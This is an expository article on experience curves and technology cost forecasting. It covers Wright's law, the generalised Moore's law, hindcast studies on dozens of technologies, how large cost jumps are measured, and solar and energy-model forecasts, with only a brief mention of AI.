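# Can experience curves anticipate sudden jumps in AI capability?

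## Experience curves and what counts as a jump

An experience curve is a rule for forecasting a product's cost from how much of it has already been made. It is one kind of performance curve, which tracks a technology's cost or performance over time or over cumulative production (the total made since the first unit) so that forecasters can extend the trend. Aircraft makers were early users of such curves, and energy analysts now apply them to solar panels and batteries. The method relies on steady improvement, and many technologies have improved by a similar percentage year after year. A sudden jump breaks that pattern, so whether the curves can anticipate one, in AI or elsewhere, depends on what they measure and what counts as a jump.

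### Wright's law and Moore's law

The rule goes back to Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. He began to study how cost varies with quantity in 1922 (Colasuonno, 1967, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*) and published his finding in 1936. Each time the number of aeroplanes built doubled, the average labour cost per plane, taken over every plane built so far, fell by a constant percentage. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a page of US government cost guidance, gives an example in which the first ten units cost $100 each on average and each doubling cuts that average by 10%, so the first twenty average $90 and the first forty $81.

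Later writers usually applied the rule to the cost of the individual unit instead. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, wrote that in aircraft assembly the fourth plane took 80% as much direct labour as the second, the eighth 80% as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth. The Boston Consulting Group introduced the name "experience curve" in 1966. Its founder, Henderson, recalls in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that the firm wanted a term for the behaviour of overall cost as distinct from labour hours.

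In symbols, Wright's law is

C = C₁ × Q^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, Q is cumulative production and b is a constant for the technology. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), wherever on the curve the doubling starts. The percentage fall per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 0.8 as a typical multiplier, which corresponds to b of about 0.32 and a learning rate of 20%. (Engineers often quote the 80% and speak of an "80% curve", so a higher figure means slower improvement.) Solar panels have had about the same learning rate, by the count in Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%*. Under this law the same percentage saving needs ever more production: if the step from unit 100 to unit 200 saves 20%, the next 20% takes another 200 units.

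Moore's law started as a prediction about computer chips. Gordon Moore of Intel forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Its generalised form covers any technology whose cost falls, or whose performance rises, by a fixed percentage each year:

C = C₀ × (1 − g)^t

with C₀ the cost at the start, g the yearly fall and t the number of years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the average fall in the price of solar modules since 1980 at about 10% a year. Here the calendar is the only input, whereas a forecast from Wright's law needs a second forecast, of production.

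The two laws fit most records almost equally well. Suppose a technology's cost falls 10% a year while its cumulative production grows 30% a year. Production then doubles in about 2.6 years, during which the cost falls to about 76% of its starting value. Plotting cost against cumulative production would therefore give a clean experience curve with a learning rate of 24%. Sahal pointed out the general relation in 1979, and it is now called Sahal's identity. The exponent b equals the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost divided by the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production, which here is 0.105 / 0.262, or 0.40. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) checked the identity on 62 technologies. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the fitted exponents clustered tightly around the values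 that the identity gives.

The two laws give different forecasts when production growth speeds up or slows down. If growth in cumulative production in the example slowed from 30% to 10% a year, the generalised Moore's law would still forecast a 10% yearly fall in cost, but Wright's law would forecast a fall of less than 4%. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, therefore recommend the generalised Moore's law for business-as-usual forecasts. A government estimating how much extra production would lower costs would want Wright's law, provided that production causes the fall in cost.

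An experience curve can fit the data exactly even when producing more does not lower costs. Clancy, in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, imagines an industry where cost falls 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production, and each 20% price cut doubles demand. Plotted as an experience curve, this industry shows a perfect 20% learning rate.

### Logarithms and prediction intervals

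Both laws describe constant percentage changes, which form a curve on ordinary axes. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a fall from $100 to $50 covers the same distance as a fall from $2 to $1, and a constant percentage change becomes a straight line. Wright's law is straight when both axes are logarithmic, and the generalised Moore's law is straight when only the cost axis is. The slope against time is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost. Actual costs fluctuate around the line, and the typical size of the yearly fluctuation is the volatility. Changes in the logarithm of cost don't depend on the units, so a forecaster can compare technologies priced in dollars per watt with those priced in dollars per tonne.

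Extending the line gives a single number for each future year, and that number will almost always be somewhat wrong. A prediction interval adds a range within which the outcome should fall with a stated probability. The interval has to widen with the forecast horizon (how far ahead the forecast looks) because each year brings new shocks that add to the old ones. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from a short record, and any error in that estimate grows with every year of extrapolation. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond gave a probability for one edge of the range, estimating a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. If 90% intervals are the right width, about one outcome in ten will fall outside them, which anyone can check given enough past forecasts.

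### Why costs fall along a curve

The oldest explanation is learning by doing, in which workers and engineers get better at a task by repeating it. Another is economies of scale, since a larger plant spreads its fixed costs over more units and can divide the work more finely. The two are hard to separate because output per month and total output usually rise together. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* describes the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber. Direct labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, while monthly deliveries rose from five planes to a peak of 362. Clancy reports an attempt to separate experience from everything else that changes with time, using American production in the Second World War, when output depended more on military need than on price. Experience accounted for 67% of the fall in labour hours and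 40% of the fall in total unit cost.

A third account, the search model, goes further and derives the shape of the curve. Engineers try changes at random and keep only the ones that lower the cost. If a single component's cost lies between 0 and 1 and each attempt draws a new cost at random from that range, the expected cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), a power law like Wright's. Successes become rarer because each one lowers the cost that the next attempt has to beat. In a real design the parts depend on one another, so a change is an improvement only if it lowers the total cost of all the parts it affects. McNerney and colleagues show that the exponent then becomes 1/(γd), where d is the number of parts that each change affects and γ measures how hard a single part is to improve. When γd is 3, the learning rate is about 20%.

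The search model can also produce jumps. In simulations by McNerney and colleagues, designs whose cost was spread over several parts that were equally hard to improve got cheaper steadily. Where one part was much harder to improve than the rest, it came to dominate the total cost, which then stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply when an attempt to improve that part succeeded. The average over many runs still followed the power law. So, at least in the model, the same process can produce both a smooth long-run curve and occasional large steps.

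### Four things people call a discontinuity

Writers on technology use "discontinuity" for at least four different events, and a performance curve copes very differently with each.

The word "jump" properly refers to a change in level, in which the record moves in a single step by far more than its usual yearly deviation and may then continue at about the old rate from the new position. Nuclear weapons caused such a jump in the energy released per weight of explosive. The research project AI Impacts, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), estimates that this step equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace.

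A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of improvement, with or without a jump. Book production in Western Europe doubled about every 104 years before the printing press and about every 43 years after it. A slope change and a jump can also happen together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend, and the yearly gain in the record rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. Slope changes are easy to miss at first but eventually matter more than jumps. If a cost that had been falling 10% a year starts to fall 20% a year, the first year's difference may be too small to distinguish from noise, but within six years the cost will be lower than if it had halved once and kept falling 10% a year.

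A jump can also be the start of a new trend. The first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956, and solar cells found their first practical use on the Vanguard I satellite in 1958. A curve drawn in 1950 could not have included either technology, since neither had a record to extend. Their similar start dates also gave no hint of how differently their prices would change. By the figures in Farmer and Lafond, the price of solar modules had dropped by a factor of about 2,330 by 2013, while electricity from nuclear plants had generally become two or three times more expensive.

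The last is a smooth trend that crosses a threshold that matters, such as the price of a competing product. Buyers may switch within a few years, and the change looks sudden to them even though the curve has no break. Performance curves can forecast this kind of jump well. A technology that costs three times as much as its rival, and falls 10% a year while the rival's price stays constant, will match it in a little over ten years. On the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Doyne Farmer on Complexity and Predicting Technological Progress*, J. Doyne Farmer said that in 2010 he extended the historical trend and predicted that solar power would be cheaper than coal-fired electricity by 2020. Farmer and Lafond attach probabilities to such crossings.

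### How large is a jump?

The raw size of an advance is a poor guide to whether it counts as a jump, because a doubling that would be astonishing in bridge-building is routine in computing. AI Impacts, which surveyed past technologies for jumps, measures them in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by two units a year, and reached 800 five years later, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress. Five years had passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and a longer one large.

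On an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. If a cost normally falls 10% a year, a sudden halving equals ln 2 / 0.105, or about 6.6 years of progress. If the halving took one year, subtracting that year's expected progress would leave a jump of 5.6 years, below the ten-year line. To reach that line in one year, the cost would have to fall by about 69%. If the cost already halves every two years, a halving equals only two years of progress. The measure also depends on the curve one assumes beforehand. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time in size if ships had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage growth rate was itself rising.

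Expressing a jump as years of progress compares it with the drift but doesn't show how surprising it was. A halving is extraordinary in a record that usually strays from its trend line by 5% a year, but would be good and not extraordinary in one that regularly swings by 40%. Anyone judging a forecast needs to compare the jump with both the drift and the volatility, because the width of a prediction interval depends on the volatility.

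A performance curve cannot predict when a jump will come, because its only inputs are past costs, dates and sometimes production, none of which shows what a laboratory is about to discover. Farmer concedes that nobody foresaw particular innovations, even where the level of performance they would bring was foreseeable. A separate question is whether the curve's forecast interval can be the right width to allow for a jump whose date nobody knows. Past jumps appear in the record as volatility, which forecasters can use to set that width. They can test the result with hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only the data available at a past date and scored against what happened.

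## Hindcasts on 62 and 53 technologies

A hindcast tests a formula on years that were left out when it was fitted. This is harder than matching a past record, because a formula with enough adjustable constants can fit almost any record and still go wrong in the first year after it ends. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to compare six laws on the records of 62 technologies, and described theirs as the first statistically rigorous comparison. Farmer and Lafond then used 53 technologies to test a method for setting the width of the prediction interval around a forecast. Lafond and colleagues did the same for Wright's law on 51. All three papers have J. Doyne Farmer as an author and draw most of their data from one collection, so they are closer to one body of evidence than to three independent ones.

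### Six laws compared

The collection is the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and others assembled at the Santa Fe Institute from research articles, government reports and market studies. The 2013 comparison included only technologies that had at least ten consecutive years of production figures and of inflation-adjusted costs or prices, and whose unit kept the same function throughout. The series ran for 10 to 39 years.

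Four of the six laws use a single input. They are the generalised Moore's law, Wright's law, a variant of Wright's law that uses cumulative production from a year earlier, and Goddard's law, which uses annual production on the view that costs fall only through economies of scale. The other two laws use two inputs. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's law combines cumulative and annual production, and William Nordhaus's combines cumulative production and time.

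For every series, the researchers took each possible past date, fitted each law to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year. They scored each forecast by the gap between its logarithm and the logarithm of the actual cost, so forecasting twice the actual cost counts as equally bad as forecasting half of it.

Nordhaus's equation fitted the early years well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final ranking. They took this as a sign of overfitting, in which an extra constant fits noise in the data. Among the remaining five, Wright's law came first and the generalised Moore's law was a close second, with a difference of borderline statistical significance. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons and the Sinclair equation did worse at long ones.

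Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The easiest products to forecast included beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium, whose costs changed by only a few per cent a year.

Errors also grew with the forecast horizon. The square root of the logarithmic error rose in a straight line, by about 0.025 for each extra year, which Nagy and colleagues express as 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew faster at longer horizons. If the root started at 0.2, for example, it would reach 0.45 after ten years and 0.7 after twenty. Squaring those gives base-ten logarithmic errors of about 0.2 and 0.49, meaning the forecasts would be wrong by factors of about 1.6 and 3.1.

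### Why two different laws forecast alike

The two laws should give different forecasts whenever production surges or slumps, but they rarely did. Part of the reason is Sahal's identity, which shows that the two laws coincide when cumulative production grows by a steady percentage. The yearly output of most goods is far from steady, but Lafond and colleagues explain that cumulative production grows more smoothly. It is a sum over all past years, so one good or bad year barely changes it.

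They derived an approximate rule for the effect. If production grows at an average rate g, and its yearly growth has a standard deviation of σ, then the variance of growth in cumulative production is about σ² × tanh(g/2). (At ordinary growth rates, the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(g/2), is almost equal to g/2.) With g and σ both at 10%, growth in cumulative production has a standard deviation of only about 2.2%. In real data for Japanese beer, the standard deviation was about 9% for growth in yearly output and 1.6% for growth in cumulative output.

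Cumulative production, then, is nearly a straight line against time on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster who knows it gains little over one who knows only the date. A clear test between the laws would need technologies with booms and slumps in output, and the database has few of them.

### A random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues had drawn the best straight line through the logarithms of past costs and extended it. Under that method a bad year leaves almost no trace. If a shortage lifts a cost 20% above the line, the forecast for next year is back on the line, as though the shortage had never happened. Farmer and Lafond replaced the line with a random walk with drift:

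y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (negative when costs fall), and n_t is the random shock in year t, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation K, the volatility. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's actual cost, so a shock that raises the cost by 20% raises every later cost by 20% too, unless another shock cancels it.

In this model a jump is one very large shock. The forecaster misses it, but the next forecast starts from the new level.

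To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond add τ times the estimated drift to the latest value. They estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. This average equals the slope of the line between the first and last points of that window, because the values in between cancel out.

The forecast can then miss because of future shocks, because of a wrong drift, or both. Each future shock has variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of shocks contribute τK². The estimated drift averages only m noisy changes, which gives it a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, and this multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two contributions gives the expected squared error:

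K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The diffusion term, τ, comes from the accumulating shocks, and the estimation term, τ²/m, comes from the uncertain drift. With five yearly changes as data, the formula gives the following results.

| Forecast horizon τ (years) | Diffusion term τ | Estimation term τ²/5 | Typical miss, in multiples of K | Typical miss if K = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | factor of 1.1 |
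| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 5.5 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 10 | factor of 2.7 |

The diffusion and drift terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the drift contributes more of the error. A longer record reduces the drift term but not the diffusion term. With 16 changes instead of five, the typical miss at twenty years drops from 10 to 6.7 times K.

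The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, K, from the same few changes. If five changes happen to vary little, the estimate will be too low and the interval too narrow. The Student t distribution allows for this by having thicker tails than the normal distribution when the sample is small. With five changes, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 estimated standard errors on either side of the forecast, compared with about 2.0 under a normal distribution.

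Dividing each miss by the estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m puts the misses for all technologies and horizons on one scale. If the model is right, the rescaled misses of two-year transistor forecasts and ten-year ammonia forecasts should follow the same t distribution. Farmer and Lafond call it a bold assumption that every technology follows the same random process with its own drift and volatility. The assumption lets them pool thousands of forecasts from series that are individually too short to test the model.

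### How the forecasts scored

Each hindcast used six years of data (m = 5), and the test included every forecast up to 20 years ahead that the series allowed, 6,391 in all. The errors grew with the horizon in the shape the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size.

To close the gap, Farmer and Lafond assumed that each year's change includes that year's shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's, a pattern known as autocorrelation. One reason to expect it is that many yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk produces some autocorrelation. They kept the forecasting rule the same and used θ only to widen the intervals.

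With θ at 0.63, the model matched the observed errors well at all horizons. To check the distribution of the errors, 10,000 copies of the dataset were simulated with the same series lengths, and the same hindcasts were run on each. In 16% to 21% of the copies, depending on the measure, the errors fit the t distribution worse than the real errors did, so the model passed. With θ at 0.25, the share was about 1% or less, so the model clearly failed.

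The 0.63 figure is somewhat suspect, though. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from the cost series themselves, it averaged about 0.25. They chose 0.63 because it makes the model's expected forecast errors match the observed ones, so it partly reflects how much the simple theory's intervals have to be widened. At long horizons and with long records, 0.63 widens them by roughly 38%, whereas 0.25 would widen them by about 21%. The whole discrepancy may come from short series, which give poor estimates of θ. Some of the excess error may also come from something other than autocorrelation, such as drifts that change. Farmer and Lafond leave open whether their model is well specified.

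The hindcasts give some evidence that drifts are fairly stable. Forecast errors kept shrinking as the window length m rose from 4 to 16, at about the rate that a constant drift would imply. If rates of improvement changed often, old data would mislead, and longer windows would eventually make forecasts worse. Fewer than a third of the series were long enough to test windows beyond 16. The forecasts were also slightly optimistic at horizons of more than 11 years, where costs tended to fall more slowly than the past rate implied.

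Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law the same way. They related each year's change in the logarithm of cost to that year's change in the logarithm of cumulative production, and again let the shocks accumulate. They excluded DNA sequencing for lack of production data, and electric ranges because their production had not grown. The hindcasts used actual future production, which real forecasters cannot know. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than the generalised Moore's law, mainly at the longest horizons, where there are few forecasts to compare. When one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

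The sizes of the errors were again compatible with the model, this time with an autocorrelation of 0.19, the average over the individual series. A value of about 0.4 matched the errors best, but the best match changed with the length of the window and the maximum horizon. Lafond and colleagues took this as a sign that the model is not quite right.

Wright's law also needs a figure for everything an industry made before its records began. The hindcasts used an estimate that assumes production had always grown at its recorded rate, which gives odd results for mature products. The measure for US milk improved by 2% a year while estimated cumulative production grew by 0.7%. The ratio implies a learning rate of 83%, meaning that doubling all the milk ever produced would cut its cost by 83%, which is implausible.

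### What the tests can show about jumps

Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear structural breaks, or points where a trend changes, which they neither modelled nor removed. Their 6,391 forecasts include all those that the breaks spoiled, so intervals fitted to the pooled errors already allow for breaks as large and as frequent as those in the sample. It counts in the method's favour that a simple rule, which used no information about any technology's particular history, still produced intervals of about the right width.

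How much this reassures us about rare jumps depends on how many jumps the sample could have contained, and the total of 6,391 hindcasts makes that number look larger than it is. Going by the series lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, US milk accounts for about 1,270 of the hindcasts, or one in five. Milk, primary magnesium, primary aluminium, transistors and DRAM memory chips together account for about half. At the 20-year horizon, only nine series are long enough to use, and milk supplies 54 of the 121 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found much the same results when they gave every technology equal weight, and when they removed a random half of the technologies. But forecasts that start a year apart for the same product cover nearly the same future, so a single jump would spoil many of them at once.

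The number of yearly cost changes, about 950 across the 53 series, is a better guide. If a typical technology had a large jump once a century, the sample would probably contain nine or ten. If it had one every thousand years, the sample might contain one or none. So the tests provide a good deal of evidence about ordinary breaks but very little about jumps that happen once in a thousand years.

The check for heavy tails was also indirect. Jumps would appear as extreme shocks, which a heavy-tailed distribution produces far more often than a normal one. Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with heavy-tailed shocks and examined how the average squared error grew with the horizon. Heavy tails raised it mainly at short horizons, whereas the real errors were too large at every horizon, so they concluded that heavy tails were not the most important cause of the excess. Heavy tails may still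 be a lesser cause, because even with θ at 0.63, the real errors one and two years ahead were visibly larger than predicted, and at one year they lay at the edge of the 95% range.

This kind of test can also count a forecast ruined by a jump as a normal result. Suppose the logarithm of a cost falls by exactly 0.10 a year, and in one year the cost also halves, an extra fall of about 0.70. While the halving is inside the five-year window, the estimated drift is −0.24 and the estimated volatility is 0.31. A forecast for ten years later is about four times too low, but the miss is within the standard error of 1.7. Forecasts made just before the halving do count as huge misses, because the volatility up to then was tiny. Pooling mixes the two kinds of forecast, and the share of the error due to jumps can't be recovered from an average squared error.

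Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, petrol, nuclear electricity and maize. That is reasonable for a method meant for improving technologies, but they applied the test to each complete series, including the years that the hindcasts went on to predict. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would keep improving. Nuclear electricity, for example, rose in cost by about 13% a year over the period in their data, and the pooled errors exclude it. Dropping these technologies probably makes the errors look somewhat smaller than a real forecaster's would have been, though it hides stagnation and reversals more than sudden advances.

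The database contains whatever series were available. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias, since the series come from published experience curves, and researchers are more likely to publish a curve for a product whose costs follow one. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of their 53 series as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those series end before the 1973 oil shock, which would have severely tested the curves for products made from petroleum.

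Requiring a constant unit excludes another kind of discontinuity. A new technology often does something its predecessor could not, so the two share no unit in which a drop in cost could appear. Similar changes occur within a single series, where a television set counts as one set however much its picture improves. Farmer and Lafond treat such defects in the data as noise that makes forecasting harder, so that better data would give better forecasts. They are probably right about ordinary errors, but a leap in quality that the unit doesn't measure would not appear in the record at all.

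### Faster technologies vary more

Technologies that improve quickly also have larger swings around their trend. Across the 53 series, Farmer and Lafond fitted the line

K = 0.02 − 0.76μ

which explains 87% of the variation in volatility between technologies. Since μ is negative for a falling cost, a faster fall means a larger K. The line changes what counts as a surprise. A technology with a drift of −0.10 should have a volatility of about 0.10, and a halving of its cost in one year would be about six volatilities from the trend. For a technology with a drift of −0.50 the expected volatility is 0.40, and the same halving is only half a volatility from the trend, an unremarkable year.

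Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relation in advance. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations. Only five series had a drift steeper than −0.30 (transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing), and none of the others was steeper than about −0.12. The straight line depends heavily on those five points and is an extrapolation for any technology that improves faster. The relation still suggests caution about a fast-improving technology with a short, smooth record, because calm early years may be a poor guide to its true volatility.

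### Does production cause the fall in cost?

A successful hindcast shows that a curve forecasts well, but not why. Clancy's imaginary industry, with its perfect but meaningless 20% learning rate, illustrates a general problem that Nordhaus set out mathematically in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2009; published in The Energy Journal in 2014). Suppose an industry's costs fall 1% a year for reasons unrelated to its own experience, such as research elsewhere, and its prices fall with them. Demand would grow 4% a year at constant prices, and each 1% cut in price adds another 1%, so output grows 5% a year. Plotting cost against output gives an experience curve with an exponent of 0.2, a learning rate of 13%, although experience has contributed nothing. If experience does contribute, with a true exponent of 0.25, the measured exponent is 0.4.

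The natural remedy is to add a time trend to the equation, so that progress from outside has its own term. Nordhaus tried this on 34 US industries. The exponents he estimated with the trend were almost uncorrelated with those he estimated without it (a correlation of 0.009). Even without the trend, only four of the 34 fell in the plausible range between 0 and 0.5. For the non-farm business sector as a whole, adding the trend moved the exponent from 0.28 to 2.15. Such instability is to be expected when cumulative production is almost a straight line against time, because no regression can then separate their effects.

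This mistake is expensive if policy depends on it, because some energy models choose technologies by a cost that subtracts the future savings expected from today's production. Nordhaus calculated that, with a measured learning exponent of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5%, such a model would understate the cost of an extra unit by 39% to 51% if the progress came from outside production.

A good answer to Nordhaus needs a period when production did not grow steadily over time, such as the Second World War. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) chose the war for this reason in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, the source of the wartime figures that Clancy reports. Output followed military need, so it rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, started in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following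 spring. Labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously, and plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic axes they still made an approximately straight line.

The study covers monthly labour hours for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, unit costs at two dates for 523 military products, and contract price indices for ten branches and groupings of the War Department. Clancy's shares for experience refer to the labour hours and unit costs, where a steady time trend accounted for the remaining third or more of the fall. In the contract prices, the trend accounted for 54% of the average fall, and most of the rest was associated with experience. In the labour data, adding the trend usually changed a product's exponent little, unlike in Nordhaus's industries. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes experience and the time trend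 as roughly equally important.

Some of these results are fragile. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer allowed each category of contract its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out their original estimate. They also had to estimate prewar production of each product, and other plausible estimates often raised the share attributed to the time trend, to about 70% at most. They found no monthly, product-level figures for research spending, which grew very fast during the war. The labour results are the strongest, but they come mainly from aircraft. The evidence supports a causal role for experience in wartime manufacturing, but the size of the effect varies widely between products.

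The dispute matters more for predicting jumps than for a business-as-usual forecast. The time trend in these regressions represents everything that affects an industry from outside its own production, including advances in other industries, and the main estimates treat its effect as a constant percentage per month. If a third or more of progress comes from outside, that share could arrive unevenly.

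### Forecasting production as well as cost

Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking, along with ongoing projects and a research agenda. The tests of Wright's law took future production as given, and one of those projects addresses this gap. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, offer a method, with known accuracy, for forecasting the spread of any technology that follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The intervals are wide, with a 90% range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year for the electricity that solar power will supply worldwide in 2050.

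The same research now includes AI. A programme at the Oxford Martin School, with Lafond as its contact, is collecting data on the energy transition and on how quickly AI tools spread and improve. Our World in Data will host the data.

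## Solar modules and genome sequencing

Farmer and Lafond's dataset of 53 technologies includes solar modules and genome sequencing. The price of solar modules (the panels that turn sunlight into electricity) followed much the same downward trend for decades, despite a long interruption. But the cost of sequencing a human genome fell at a fairly steady rate for six years and then dropped about twentyfold in one year.

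### The forecast for solar modules

The solar record that Farmer and Lafond used ends in 2013, when a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. It contains 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. With the autocorrelation θ included, their formula for the variance of the error τ years ahead is

K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

When θ is zero, this simplifies to K² × (τ + τ²/m). For a ten-year forecast with m at 33 and θ at 0.63, the expression in square brackets is 32.9. Dividing by 1.40 and taking the square root gives 4.85, and multiplying by the volatility gives a standard deviation of 0.73 in the logarithm of the price, or a factor of about 2.1 in either direction. Ten years of drift lower the logarithm by 1, so the median forecast is 37% of the starting price.

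| Year | Median price per watt (2013 dollars) | Within one standard deviation | Within two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.41 | $0.23 to $0.73 | $0.13 to $1.30 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15 to $0.62 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05 to $0.42 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the cost of a module in 2023 at about $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars. Allowing for US inflation, that is about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars, which is roughly a fifth, or about a third of a standard deviation, below the median forecast. The trend had held, and if anything costs had fallen slightly faster than it implied.

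One good result barely tests whether the intervals were the right width. The wider range for 2023 would have included a price four times the median or a quarter of it, so only a dramatic change could have put the price outside it. The evidence for the width comes from the thousands of hindcasts on other technologies.

### The plateau and the fall after 2010

Solar prices did not fall smoothly. On Hear This Idea, Farmer described a period from 2000 to 2010 when shortages of materials kept prices roughly flat, followed by a steep fall once Chinese manufacturers became involved. He said that his methods could have predicted neither. (The cause of the fall is less clear than the fall itself. Baumgärtner and Farmer attribute only about 0.05% of the whole decline in solar energy costs to China.)

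The plateau widened the forecast range. The line that Farmer and Lafond fitted across all 53 technologies gives a volatility of about 0.10 for a typical technology with solar's drift, but solar's was 0.15. They say that the large deviation from trend in the early 2000s is one reason their range is so wide. With a volatility of 0.10, the ten-year range would have been a factor of 1.6 either way instead of 2.1. The range was wide enough to include the next shock because the data already included one of about the same size.

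The two ways of extending a trend also gave different forecasts after the plateau. The solar data of Nagy and colleagues ended in 2009, shortly after costs had risen. Their fitted line forecast an immediate return to the old trend, whereas a random walk would have started from the raised cost. The shortage passed, so the line was the better forecast in this case, even though the random walk forecasts better on average across technologies.

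Their forecast was for the cost of electricity from rooftop-sized systems, not for modules. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges show the typical error and are not 95% intervals. Baumgärtner and Farmer's figures for 2023 allow a rough check. Suppose a system costs $260 per kilowatt for the module and $600 for everything else, such as wiring, installation and permits, and produces 15% of its theoretical maximum. Its electricity costs about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour if financing and upkeep take 9% of the system's cost each year, and about 8.5 cents if they take 13%.

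By 2023 the central forecast had fallen to just over 4 cents. Electricity was probably more expensive than the curve implied, though within the range, while modules were slightly cheaper than theirs implied. But national costs differ by about a factor of ten, so no single figure is enough for the comparison.

Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at current rates, so growth has to slow before then. The generalised Moore's law doesn't account for this slowdown and gives a median cost for solar electricity of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible production scenarios. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

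### Energy models and expert forecasts

The curves look even better when compared with the forecasts governments were using. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installed solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine research teams had produced them with integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the energy system together and inform international climate policy. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

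Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year leaves 77% of the original cost, and a fall of 15% a year leaves 20%. Solar's long-run drift of −0.10 would have left 37%. The curve therefore also overestimated costs in the 2010s, but if whole-system costs were as volatile as module prices, the error was within one standard deviation.

Many of the models that did so badly contained an experience curve, but their builders had also limited how quickly solar power could spread and set floor costs below which its price could not fall. They did this because a model that minimises costs with perfect foresight would otherwise build solar plants faster than anyone could in practice. But actual costs repeatedly fell through the floors, and Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for setting any. They also accept that the modelling teams did not intend their projections as forecasts.

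Their own method adds error ranges to Wright's law. They tested it on past data for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). For the first three, most later costs fell inside the 95% intervals. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate and had wide intervals because the record was short and volatile. As in the earlier tests of Wright's law, these tests used actual later production rather than forecasts of it.

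In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law. They checked forecasts made from various past years against costs in 2019. The models' ranges included the actual cost more often than the experts' did, and their medians were closer to it. Every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. The experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030, which is worrying because their earlier ranges had missed the actual cost more often.

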